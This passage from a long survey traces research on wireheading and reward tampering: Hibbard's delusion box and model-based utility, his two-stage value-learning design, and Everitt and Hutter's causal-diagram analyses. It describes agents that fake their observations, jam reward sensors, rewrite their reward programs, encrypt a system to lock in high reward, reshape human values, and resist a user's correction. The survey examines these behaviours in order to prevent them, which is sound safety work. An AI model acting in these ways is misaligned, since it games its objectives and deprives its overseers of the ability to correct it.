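In the first example, the agent can't fake the variable it values because that variable never appears in its observations. Hibbard's second example lacks this protection, because the agent's only observation, *o*, shows the variable *s* unless the agent overwrites *o*. The value of *s* changes at random every four steps, and *r* and *v* together count the steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess at one step equals *s* at the next.

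An honest agent can predict *s* on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps the box on can soon only guess *s*, and its average falls to 0.5.

Hibbard's figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees the current value of *s* before it guesses the next one. In his formal framework, the agent acts before it observes, so it learns each value one step too late to use it for the following guess. This lowers the figure with the box off to 0.75, which is still much better than the agent does with the box on.

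The specification requires Hibbard's agent to predict "the environment variable that is observed". If the designers had asked it to predict the observation *o*, the agent could have used the box to make *o* equal to its own guess and scored 1 every time. The agent can tell the variable from the observation because it experimented during training. When it overwrote *o* for a step or two and then stopped, *o* went back to its earlier value, so the environment must have stored that value somewhere else.

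Even so, this agent doesn't always need accurate observations. It needs to see *s* only once after each change, so it could fake the other three of every four observations without losing anything. Hibbard compared always observing accurately with always faking observations, and his result rules out only delusion that deprives the agent of information it needs.

### Why looking pays

Hibbard explained both examples the same way. To maximize utility, he wrote, such agents need to "sharpen the probabilities" of the model's hidden states, which requires them to keep observing the environment.

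This fits his examples because both agents score points for correct guesses. With most goals, greater certainty doesn't raise the expected score by itself. Suppose the cleaning robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the office is clean. Looking will settle the question, but on average it won't raise that probability. Looking helps if the robot can act on what it sees. If someone has spilled coffee in one of two rooms and the robot has time to mop only one, it scores 0.5 on average by choosing blindly and 1 by looking first.

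A standard theorem of decision theory is that a free observation never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, and raises it if the observation might improve the agent's decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses this idea to define an incentive to observe something. In one example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat. Knowing how active the person is would help the system, but an estimate of walking distance would not, because the estimate comes from a step count the system already has.

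A model-based agent therefore leaves its observations unaltered as long as its model represents fake observations as fake, so that they give it no utility, and it needs real observations to choose its actions well. The second condition fails in a deterministic world that the agent has fully learned. If the chance of a flip in the first example were zero, the agent could calculate *r* correctly forever and would neither gain nor lose by turning on the box. But with the box on, it would no longer notice if its model turned out to be wrong.

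Hibbard pointed out this exception himself. In 2014 he answered that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. This is a good reason to expect some incentive to look, but it may be very small. If the chance of a flip were one in a million, an agent's prediction would still be right with probability 0.99995 after 50 unobserved chances for a flip. The agent would turn on the box for any benefit worth more than 0.00005 a step, such as the electricity saved by switching off a camera. An agent that guards something in a sealed vault might well be in this position.

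Another limit comes from a simplification in the examples, where the agents can guess *s*, *r* and *v* but can't affect them. If the second agent could stop *s* from changing, it would do so without tampering with its observations, because it would then score 1 on every step instead of 0.875. A machine rewarded for human happiness has a similar option if it can make people easier to satisfy. Computing utility from a world model doesn't remove that option, because the altered people would be satisfied in the world as well as in the model.

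Hibbard gave two examples but no general proof. He also warned that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. In the first example, the model might have had no unobserved variable, or two.

### What the agent can learn about its own senses

Soon after Hibbard's paper appeared, LessWrong users were discussing how to give AIXI a utility function. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, wanted to tie the agent's planning to patterns in the environment, but admitted that the hard part was recognizing and describing the patterns we value. One reader asked how a machine could tell real utility from apparent utility if its senses were its only source of information.

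In Hibbard's examples, the agent learns the difference by switching the box on and off. This wouldn't work for tampering that the agent can't undo. If someone else had held *b* at 1 throughout training, the agent would have seen only *c* and *d*. The simplest model would have left out *s*, *r* and *v*, and the specification would have had nothing in the model to match.

A reader of *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*, a follow-up post, raised a related problem. An agent with limited computing power has to use approximate models, and because it selects them for how well they predict its observations, they may poorly approximate the things its utility function is about. Hibbard's formula for choosing a model has the same weakness because it ignores utility. His first example avoids the problem because *r* becomes *v* one step later, and the agent observes *v*. If *r* never affected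 any observation, the shortest model would leave it out, even if the designers cared about it.

The post also contains a proof that looks more general than Hibbard's examples. The proof gives each possible environment its own utility function and averages the results, weighted by each environment's probability. This is just as expressive as a single utility function over histories. In every environment where the agent could build a delusion box, the designers can assign zero to any history in which it does. The agent will then take the action that builds the box only if that action does some good in another environment it thinks likely, where the action isn't self-delusion. The proof assumes that the designers were "smart enough" to identify all the environments where a delusion box is possible, and identifying them is most of the problem. The post's title refers to an example in which designers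 want a damsel in distress rescued but assign scores to what the agent would see, and the agent finds it easier to save a princess by playing *Super Mario*.

### Why this doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau

Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer and goal-seeker use the delusion box because these agents' utility depends only on what they observe. Hibbard's utility function also depends on the agent's actions, so his result is consistent with Ring and Orseau's.

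In the first example, suppose the agent has just observed *o* = 1. If the box was off, *r* will certainly be 1 at the next step. If the box was on and the agent had chosen *c* = 1, the observation is no evidence about *r*. A utility function that depends only on observations must give both cases the same score. Hibbard's function can distinguish them, because the history includes the agent's actions and the model uses them to calculate the probability of each hidden state. If designers left actions out of this calculation, the agent could not account for the times when its observations are no evidence about *r*.

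The designers could also have set the score to zero whenever *b* is 1, which Hibbard mentioned as a trivial solution. His agent doesn't need this exception, because having to match *r* already leads it to avoid the box.

### Whether the agent would change its goal

An agent that won't fake its observations might still rewrite its utility function so that faking them became worthwhile. Hibbard considered this in both versions of the paper. In Proposition 3 of the draft, he states that after any history, no other policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) is worth more to the agent than the one it already follows. For the proof, he assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate γ and that utility never exceeds 1 per step.

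Under those assumptions, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99, so no rival policy can beat the agent's by more than that. The agent's policy already takes the best available action at each step, so any advantage would have to come from later steps. Discounting reduces that advantage by 1 percent for each step of delay, so an advantage of 100 that begins 1,000 steps from now is worth only about 0.004 today. The same argument works for any number of steps, so the advantage must be zero.

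The draft treated a modified agent as just another fixed policy. The published version lets a policy choose its own successor. After a history *h*, policy π chooses both an action *a*′ and the policy π′ that will take over at the next step:

$$\pi(h)=\langle a',\pi'\rangle,\qquad v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha')$$

Proposition 4 states that the optimal policy π\* always chooses itself as its successor. It assumes that the discount rate is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. A better successor would have to make a better choice than π\* after at least one possible observation, but π\* by definition makes the best choice after every history.

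The agent in the first example, with γ = 0.99, keeps its goal for the same reason as Dewey's cleaning robot. Under its current utility function, honest matching is worth 100, and the random guesses it would make after rewriting itself are worth 50.

Everitt and colleagues pointed out that Proposition 4 shows only that an optimal policy without self-modification exists. Hibbard's argument also relies heavily on his third assumption, that an agent won't change its program unless it expects to gain by it. Suppose an agent doesn't predict that rewriting its program will affect its later actions. It expects neither a gain nor a loss from the change, so under this rule it leaves its program alone. Without the rule, it might change the program for no reason and wreck itself.

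They proved a stronger result for agents that do foresee the effects of modifying themselves and judge those effects by their present utility function. Such an agent makes only changes that leave it acting just as well by its original utility function, no matter how it breaks ties. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually encounters, so a modified policy might still behave badly in others.

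A reader of Heinisch's post gave an example that shows why the agent needs this foresight. An agent chooses between A and B twice. Under its current utility function, AA is worth 10, AB is worth −1, BA is worth 0 and BB is worth 1. The agent knows that after the first choice, a program will rewrite this function to swap the values of AA and AB. If the agent ignores this, it chooses A and expects 10, but its later self chooses B, and the result is worth −1 by the original function. If it takes the change into account, it chooses B first, its later self also chooses B, and the result is worth 1.

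Proposition 4 applies to reward maximizers as well as to agents with model-based utility functions. A reward maximizer that satisfies the assumptions would keep its goal and continue using the delusion box to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues give a similar warning about their own theorem, with the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Under the theorem, the agent won't replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, but it might still alter the chessboard program to receive a high reward without winning.

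Hibbard argued that Proposition 4 does not prevent an agent from improving its world model, although it may seem to. He reasoned that an agent can't use its present beliefs about the future to judge whether other beliefs would be more accurate, so it has to judge them by how well they explain its past. The rule for choosing a model already does this.

However, a model-based agent that keeps learning has a problem that Hibbard described only in 2014. Its utility function depends on its model, so a better model can change what it values. Suppose a robot's model represents mess only as things lying on the floor, and a better model would also include mold behind the walls. Under its present utility function, any time spent on mold would be wasted, so the robot has a reason to block the update. Hibbard called this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. His book's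 proof that the first agent won't delude itself uses a model the agent has already finished learning.

### Drug addiction and the hair dryer

In a one-page note dated April 18, 2013, Hibbard defended the design by examining his own motives. He wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his motives are defined in terms of his world model. He uses that model to predict that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife and others close to him. He values those things now, so he counts the change as a bad consequence.

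This illustrates Proposition 4 well, since Hibbard judges a change in his motives by the motives he already has. It is less helpful for the delusion box, which changes what an agent observes but not its goals. His dogs are a better example of that, because a recording of contented dogs wouldn't satisfy him if he knew he had switched it on himself. People are imperfect evidence for either claim, since some understand what a drug will do and take it anyway. The 2011 draft says only that most people avoid such drugs.

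In the note, Hibbard also answered the objection that the design needs an accurate model. He argued that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

He was right that any capable agent needs a reasonably accurate model, but errors that make self-delusion attractive can be harder to detect than mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. An agent that makes the pistol mistake will be wrong about what happens when it pulls the trigger. A robot that believes putting on its lens cap cleans the floor correctly predicts that its camera images will be black while the cap is on, so the images don't reveal its error. Because the robot looks for the plan with the highest score, it is also especially likely to act on an error that makes a plan look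 better than it is.

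## Hibbard's retraction and his two-stage design, 2012 to 2014

In September 2012, a few months after publishing his work on model-based utility functions, Hibbard admitted an error in his 2001 proposal to reward machines for human happiness. He now thought such a machine would modify people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". He still rejected the claim that his machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, but called that argument moot now that he had admitted the true error.

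Hibbard treated the error as a problem with reinforcement learning, but it also arises in machines without a reward signal, including those with model-based utility functions.

### An accurate model of an altered person

Suppose a care machine looks after Tom, who has bad knees and loves walking in the hills. Its utility is the rating, from 0 to 1, that its world model predicts Tom will give his own life. It can help him with his exercises, and he will then walk again and rate his life at 0.7. It can also operate on his brain so that he only wants to lie on the floor, and he will then rate his life at 1.

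If the machine operates, it isn't deluding itself. Its cameras work, so its observations match the world, and its model correctly represents Tom as lying on the floor and delighted to be there. A delusion box, by contrast, makes an agent's observations differ from the world, and a good model keeps track of the difference.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, expected much the same from a very capable machine built to satisfy human desires. It could probably get more utility by rewiring people to be fully satisfied "lying quietly on the ground" than by building them a utopia. Rewiring avoids two problems that a utopia would face. A person's desires can be inconsistent, so that no possible world satisfies them all, and different people's desires conflict.

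Hibbard's remedy, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), is to judge the future by the values people have now. Let *V*(*d*, *s*, *z*) be the value that person *d*, as they are at time *s*, gives to a possible future *z*, and let *D* be the set of people. Hibbard first considered the average on the left below and then replaced it with the one on the right:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}V(d,\text{later},z)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}f\bigl(V(d,\text{now},z)\bigr)$$

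The function *f* gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Tom today might rate a future in which he walks at 0.7 and one in which he lies happily on the floor at 0.05, so the machine helps him with his exercises. It gains nothing by changing his opinion, because the formula doesn't include his later opinion. Dewey's cleaning robot kept its utility function for a similar reason, but in this design the values that need protecting belong to people.

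### An observer that does not act

The machine still has to find out what people value now. Muehlhauser and Helm reviewed the psychology literature and concluded that people can't accurately write down their own values. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments they cited in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it.

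Hibbard hoped a machine could learn human values statistically. Translation programs had learned languages this way, from large samples of actual use, with better results than programs that used rules written by linguists. But learning human values would take powerful AI, which isn't safe until it has those values. He tried to break this circle by dividing the work between two agents.

One agent watches people and their surroundings, without acting, for a period set by its designers, then selects the program that best explains its whole history. This program has to model how people respond to an AI's actions, but letting the agent act would be dangerous. In Hibbard's design, many "surrogate" agents therefore talk with people while the observing agent watches.

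Hibbard proved that the observer can find its model in a finite number of steps. A program that lists the observations reproduces the history perfectly, and because he gave a program of *n* bits a prior weight of 4^(−*n*), no longer program can score higher. If the listing program is 1,000 bits long, the observer has to search about 2^1,001 programs, far more than any computer could check.

Hibbard also proved that the observer will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The report can't change the history, which is complete before the observer starts its calculation. The observer also makes no predictions, so it can't choose a report for its effect on people.

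This second proof shows that the observer has no reason to lie about its model, but not that the model describes people accurately. The design also assumes that the surrogates are safe and have human-level intelligence, so it needs many safe AIs before it can start. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that each surrogate talks to only one person and never to other surrogates, so none can build a model of human society. That should make large-scale manipulation harder. A surrogate might still influence the person it talks to, and the observer would then learn the altered values as if they were the person's own.

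### Asking simulated people

Once the model is good enough, another agent takes over and acts in the world. Its designers give it a list of everyone alive at that time. To score a possible future, the agent uses the model to simulate each person as they are now, lets the simulated person explore that future interactively, and asks for a score between 0 and 1. The same person might give different scores, so the agent averages them, weighted by probability. This lets it ask people about an enormous number of particular futures instead of asking them to state principles.

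The function *f* rises more steeply at low scores. With *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − *x*²)/2, for example, raising someone from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.24 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.14. Because the list of people is fixed, the agent has no reason to create new people who are easier to please. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives dead people a score of 0, which keeps the safeguard in Hibbard's 2004 design against killing unhappy people.

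Hibbard admitted that he couldn't prove the agent would avoid all unintended behavior, but he argued that it would never cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value. However, that low value doesn't stop the agent from choosing a plan with a small risk of extinction. Suppose people give an average of 0.70 to life as it is, and a plan would raise this to 0.72 but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Leaving *f* aside, the plan is worth about 0.99 × 0.72, or 0.713, which is more than 0.70, so the agent adopts it.

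The simulated people may also be bad judges. Nobody has lived in most of the futures they explore, so the observer has little evidence of how people would react to them. If the model wrongly predicts a score of 0.99 for one future in a million, the agent will aim for that future.

Another weakness is that the simulated people see the future through the same interface that gives the agent its observations. A plan that put a pleasant fake scene in front of the cameras might therefore score well, which is the kind of failure that model-based utility was supposed to prevent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions the alternative of extracting people's values from the model without using this interface, but says "we do not know how to do that".

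Hibbard wanted designers to test their proposals first. In a companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, he used the observer's model to build a simulated world where they could run a proposed agent and look at the future it produced. Nobody looks at the results until the simulation ends, and the agent's utility is zero after that, because the agent might otherwise offer the viewers a bribe. The test could expose a design that the model itself predicts will go badly wrong. It would be less useful for finding mistakes about what people value, because the simulated world would contain the same mistakes.

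### When people change for good reasons

Never updating the learned values would protect Tom from surgery, but it would also stop the machine from responding if he changed his mind for good reasons. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore had the acting agent periodically relearn its model and people's values. He also suggested updating the list of people, with those already on it deciding by consensus who else counts as human.

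Relearning gives the agent a new reason to interfere. Suppose it adopts Tom's latest values every January and expects him to take up sailing in the autumn and lose interest in the hills. By its current values, any time it later spends on boats will be wasted, so it has a reason to cancel the January update or keep Tom away from the harbor. Hibbard had noticed the same inconsistency between a utility function and an agent's definition in agents with improving models. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* applies the same term to an agent that maximizes utility under constraints, since it has a reason to remove the constraints.

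If the agent instead plans to satisfy whatever values Tom will have later, it again has a reason to perform the surgery. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls this "corrupting the reward generator", meaning that the agent alters the people whose judgments determine its score.

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, tried to avoid both problems with an agent that learns from its own record which actions lead to high value. The agent scores what followed each past action by the values people had just before it. It then checks whether people came to value the same events more highly:

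$$\delta(n)=\text{value judged by people at time }n\;-\;\text{value judged by people just before the action}$$

Hibbard offered three versions of the test. The strictest gives an action a value of zero if δ is positive at any later time. The others use the average of δ or its trend. From these corrected values, the agent learns how people's standards develop without learning that it can benefit by lowering them. Because the agent also learns to predict how values are updated, Hibbard thought it would have less reason to resist the updates.

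The strictest version of Hibbard's test gives the surgery on Tom a score of zero. Tom valued lying on the floor at 0.05 before the operation and at 1 afterwards, so δ is 0.95. But suppose the machine teaches a girl to play the piano. She values a year of practice at 0.4 before the lessons and at 0.8 once she can play, so δ is 0.4 and the lessons also score zero. Hibbard expected advanced AI to improve education, and he named education as a major cause of changes in human values, so his strictest test would penalize something he hoped for.

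The test can also count changes the machine didn't cause. If Tom becomes more contented with age, δ is positive for whatever the machine did beforehand. Even if the test were always right about past actions, it would help only if the agent generalized correctly to new ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would, and suggested estimating the probability instead.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this choice between present and later values with a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change how a person scores events. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob scores the first one −100, but seeing it converts him, and he scores each later one +100. If the AI maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at the time of each event, it converts him whenever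 it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero. If it uses his original values throughout, as Hibbard's 2012 formula does, it doesn't show him the theories.

The result is worse if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI arrives. An AI scored by his initial values would then keep him a believer, and draw him back in if he started to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodic retraining may not prevent it, because Bob may repeat the preference the AI has been maintaining. Hibbard's relearning agent could have the same problem.

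Using initial values doesn't always stop an AI from changing people, either. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial values urges him to become a poet and then to remain one, although by his later values every further step is worth −10. Letting Derek explore that future in advance, as in Hibbard's design, might not help, because he wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy.

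Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found flaws in all of them. Some reward the AI for influencing people in ways they may not want, while others are so restrictive that in many cases the AI can only do nothing. One of the restrictive objectives requires people's values to develop just as they would have without the AI. Under this objective, Tom's mellowing would not count against the AI, but the piano lessons would be ruled out if they changed the girl's values. Similarly, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a snapshot of people's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term values, but that an AI that satisfies whatever they currently say they want may have shaped those wants.

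### How far the idea spread

A small group of researchers quickly accepted that an advanced AI should value states of the world instead of reward. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm set aside "today's reinforcement learning agents", which might hijack their own reward. They considered a future AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs", and cited Dewey and Hibbard. They didn't explain how to build such an AI, and most of their chapter is about which values it should have.

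Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, compared ways for an agent to plan when its own utility function may change. It could judge the future by its present function, by the function it will have at each step, or by the one it will have at the end. Carroll and colleagues later considered the same three choices for human values. Heinisch preferred the second but conceded in the comments that such an agent might give up its ability to choose in exchange for maximum utility. A month later, *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* proposed scoring each program that might be generating the world, together with the agent's actions.

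Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, reports that the Singularity Institute gave Hibbard its prize for the two-stage paper at a conference in Oxford that December. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, an article for a wider audience, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) presented model-based utility as a way to avoid wireheading if the agent has some foreknowledge of a partly random environment. The machine that operates on Tom could also have such foreknowledge.

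Most of this early support came from people connected with one institute, so it is weak evidence of wider adoption. In 2019, Hibbard called his prize-winning paper "largely forgotten". He was writing about *Human Compatible*, that year's book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which he saw as a vindication. Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behavior.

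Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, matched each of Russell's principles to a part of his own design. The two proposals have a lot in common. Both would learn a separate model of each person's preferences, and both would let people judge possible futures, though Russell suggested films where Hibbard had interactive simulations. The comparison is less convincing on uncertainty. Russell advised always leaving some probability for every logically possible preference. Hibbard replied that his agent does this, but it selects the most probable program and discards the rest, so it can be uncertain only about what that program leaves open. He also did not settle how people today would value futures in which an AI had changed their values, although his 2012 remedy relies on their disliking the changes we would want to prevent.

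## Causal analyses of when tampering pays, 2016 to 2021

Hibbard's two examples did not show which other agents would leave their observations alone. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter addressed this question in 2016 with a short proof. From 2019, Everitt and several co-authors drew diagrams of causes and effects and looked for paths by which an agent could raise its reward without doing the task.

### Inner reward and received reward

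Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. In their example, it plays chess. Its action changes the state of the world, and a judge who sees the true state issues an inner reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent receives only the number that its reward sensor reports:

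$$s=(\check s,d),\qquad \check r=u^*(s),\qquad r=d(\check r)$$

The state *s* consists of the inner state *š*, which is everything except the sensor, including the chessboard, and the sensor's condition *d*. This condition is a function that turns the judge's number *ř* into the agent's number *r*. A working sensor leaves the number unchanged, while a jammed one might turn every number into 1. The judge's utility function is *u*\*.

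An agent that maximizes *r* will jam the sensor if it can. Suppose instead that the designers give the agent a utility function *u* that depends only on the inner state. If *B* is the probability the agent assigns to each outcome of an action *a*, the value of the action is

$$V(a)=\sum_{\check s}u(\check s)\sum_{d}B(\check s,d\mid a)=\sum_{\check s}u(\check s)\,B(\check s\mid a)$$

The sensor drops out of the sum because *u* does not depend on it. For example, playing on is worth 0.2 if it gives the agent a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of losing. Jamming the sensor while the clock runs out is worth −1, whatever the sensor then reports.

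The proof requires that *u* not depend on the sensor. A utility function over world states can still depend on it, because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function that takes the whole state as input and returns the number the sensor would report. An agent with this function jams the sensor just as a reward maximizer would. A slight dependence is less dangerous, because if the sensor's condition can change the score by at most 0.01, the agent won't give up more than 0.01 of real utility to tamper with it.

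Everitt and Hutter presented this as a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. In a footnote, they report that Hibbard disagreed and told them privately that his model-based utility functions were different in spirit. They reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both. The footnote doesn't give his reasons, but the designs do differ. Hibbard's agent has to learn from experience that its observations can be false, and then find in its model whatever its designers care about. The proof starts after both steps have succeeded, with the world already divided into a sensor and everything else, and a utility function that refers only to everything else.

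### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter doubted that designers could write a utility function over an agent's inner states for a vague goal such as making people happy, especially if those states were as hard to interpret as a neural network's. They therefore kept the reward signal but treated it as evidence about which utility function is right, as Dewey's value learner can. The agent starts with a set of candidate functions and a probability *C*(*u*) for each. When it receives reward *r* in state *s*, it discards every candidate that gives *s* a value other than *r*.

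This change has no effect by itself. All the remaining candidates score the state at *r*, so the state's expected utility is *r* and the agent is a reward maximizer again. Suppose the chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at 1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The agent could lose on purpose and jam its sensor at 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the agent would conclude that losing had been the goal. It expects a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from the neutral position.

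To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if two predictions agree in every state it might lead to:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

The left side is the probability that the sensor will report *r*, and the right side is the probability, according to the candidate functions, that the state deserves *r*. In the lost game, the candidates predict −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, but a jammed sensor is certain to report 1. These probabilities differ, so the agent may not jam the sensor. It is still allowed to lose without jamming the sensor, but that has an expected value of −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

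Everitt and Hutter proved that under this constraint, the agent values each state using the probabilities it gives the candidate functions before it sees the reward, though it can still learn from the reward afterwards. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't be evidence that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. The constraint implies a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics.

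The constraint does allow some tampering. In the neutral position, the agent may jam its sensor at 0, because the reward would have been 0 anyway, but it gains nothing by doing so. (The paper says that this is also allowed in the lost game. By its own definition it isn't, since neither candidate gives a lost game 0.)

In a small test, an agent could choose any of 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions. A reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent worked out the probabilities of ten candidate functions from two states known to have accurate sensors. Under most settings, the constraint then limited it to states with accurate sensors.

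The test conditions were favorable because the designers knew which states to trust and had a short list of candidates. A broader list might include the function that assigns each state the reward the sensor reports there. No reported reward can be evidence against this candidate, because its values always match the sensor's reports. The designers therefore have to give it a very low probability at the start. Everitt and Hutter also left agents that act more than once to later work.

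### Reading a causal influence diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) is about agents that act repeatedly. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined Everitt and Hutter for a 2021 revision, which also became a journal article. All versions use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's actions, circles for events and diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximize. A solid arrow means one thing directly affects another. A dotted arrow into an action shows the information the agent has when it acts.

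An action can affect only what lies downstream of it, and the agent gains by affecting something only if a reward lies further downstream. Tampering with a thing *X* can therefore be a means to reward only if the diagram contains a path

$$A\;\to\;\cdots\;\to\;X\;\to\;\cdots\;\to\;R$$

from an action *A* to a reward *R*, following the arrows all the way.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved this rule for diagrams with a single decision. In one of their examples, a system earns reward when a user clicks on the posts it recommends. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the diagram has a path through the opinions. The incentive is defined by a hypothetical case in which the system shows sports posts, but the user's opinions change as if the posts had been about politics. If the expected number of clicks would be different in that case,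 the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions.

The proof shows that such an incentive requires a path, and that any diagram with a path can be filled in with numbers that create the incentive, though the actual numbers may not. For example, if a reward program already gives the maximum in every state, the agent has nothing to gain by altering it, even though the diagram contains a path through the program.

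Designers can use the rule to look for paths to remove. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions, so that changing those opinions has no effect on the reward. Hibbard's 2012 remedy for the machine that might operate on Tom similarly scores the future by the values Tom has now. The recommender's separate model must, however, predict clicks from the user's original opinions, not from opinions that earlier posts have already changed.

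*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive in this sense, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something, from an intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. Both require the same kind of path.

### A reward program within reach

The 2019 paper's running example is a simple computer game on a grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the reward is

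$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The two Θs are settings of the reward program. They start at 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent can switch either one between 1 and −1 by walking onto that setting's tile on the grid.

Suppose the agent can deliver either one diamond, or one diamond and two rocks. With the original settings, the diamond alone earns 1 per step, and adding the rocks lowers this to −1. If the agent first switches the rock setting, the same delivery of a diamond and two rocks earns 3. A reward maximizer therefore switches the setting and fills the goal area with rocks as well as diamonds. This is reward function tampering, because the agent changes the rule that computes its reward.

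Everitt and Hutter also imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in a computer's memory whose value always matches its own reward. The administrator sets the variable far above its normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it. In both examples, the diagram contains two kinds of path from the agent's actions to its reward. One goes through the state of the task, as the designers intend, and the other goes through the reward program.

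Encrypting or isolating the program might block the second path for a while. But Everitt and Hutter expected a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defenses, so they preferred to remove its reason for trying.

### Scoring the future by the present reward function

Their remedy, current-reward-function optimization, is to let the agent consult the reward program about states it has not visited. An agent planning at step *t* normally predicts the rewards it will receive, each computed by whatever program is running at the time. Under the new rule, it uses the program running now to score every later state:

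$$\sum_{k>t}R(S_k;\Theta_k)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{k>t}R(S_k;\Theta_t)$$

Here *Sₖ* is the state of the task at step *k*, and Θₖ is the reward program's settings at that step. In the example, the agent still predicts that it would receive a reward of 3 per step after switching the rock setting, but it scores that future by the present settings. These give the full load −1, so the agent delivers only the diamond. It might prefer different present settings, but no action can change the settings in place when it chooses.

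Dewey's cleaning robot had already kept its utility function for the same reason, and Everitt and Hutter trace the remedy back to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* reports a test of the remedy in another version of the game, where the agent can push around the words that describe the reward. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to change the description and collect rocks. A second agent learned to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds each action would lead to, then pursued whichever the current description rewarded. It collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at gathering diamonds.

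### Agents that foresee a change of objective

The reward program may still change, by accident or because the user corrects it. Suppose it rewards both rocks and diamonds until step 50, when the user changes it to reward only diamonds. An agent that always follows the current program collects rocks for 50 steps and then pushes them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter call this time-inconsistency and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

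If the agent takes the coming update into account, it predicts that its later self will undo its work. This is a loss under its present reward function, so it has a reason to prevent the update. Such an agent will protect its reward program against accidents and attackers, but it may also resist its own user. In the diagram, the path runs from the agent's first action to the later reward program, then through the agent's later actions to the state of the task.

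The other design plans as if all its later actions will serve the present reward function, even though they may not. It therefore has no incentive to prevent or cause a change to the program. Everitt's earlier work on self-modification treated this assumption as a danger to the agent itself, but here it is an advantage because the user can correct the agent without resistance.

The agent won't help with the correction, though. If the connection that carries updates breaks, the agent has no particular reason to repair it. It might also do something that a later update can't undo. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the agent can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It predicts that a million diamonds will be plenty for the user and any more will be a nuisance, but it starts the process anyway because its current reward function counts every diamond. The user can change the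 reward function after the first million, but that won't stop the process.

An engineer may choose between these designs without realizing it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent actually takes, may naturally take future changes into account, while Q-learning may ignore them because it assumes the best possible action at each later step.

Both designs also assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the program and would deal only with partners that had a certain goal, the agent might do better even under its current reward function by changing the program.

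### Taping diamonds to the lens

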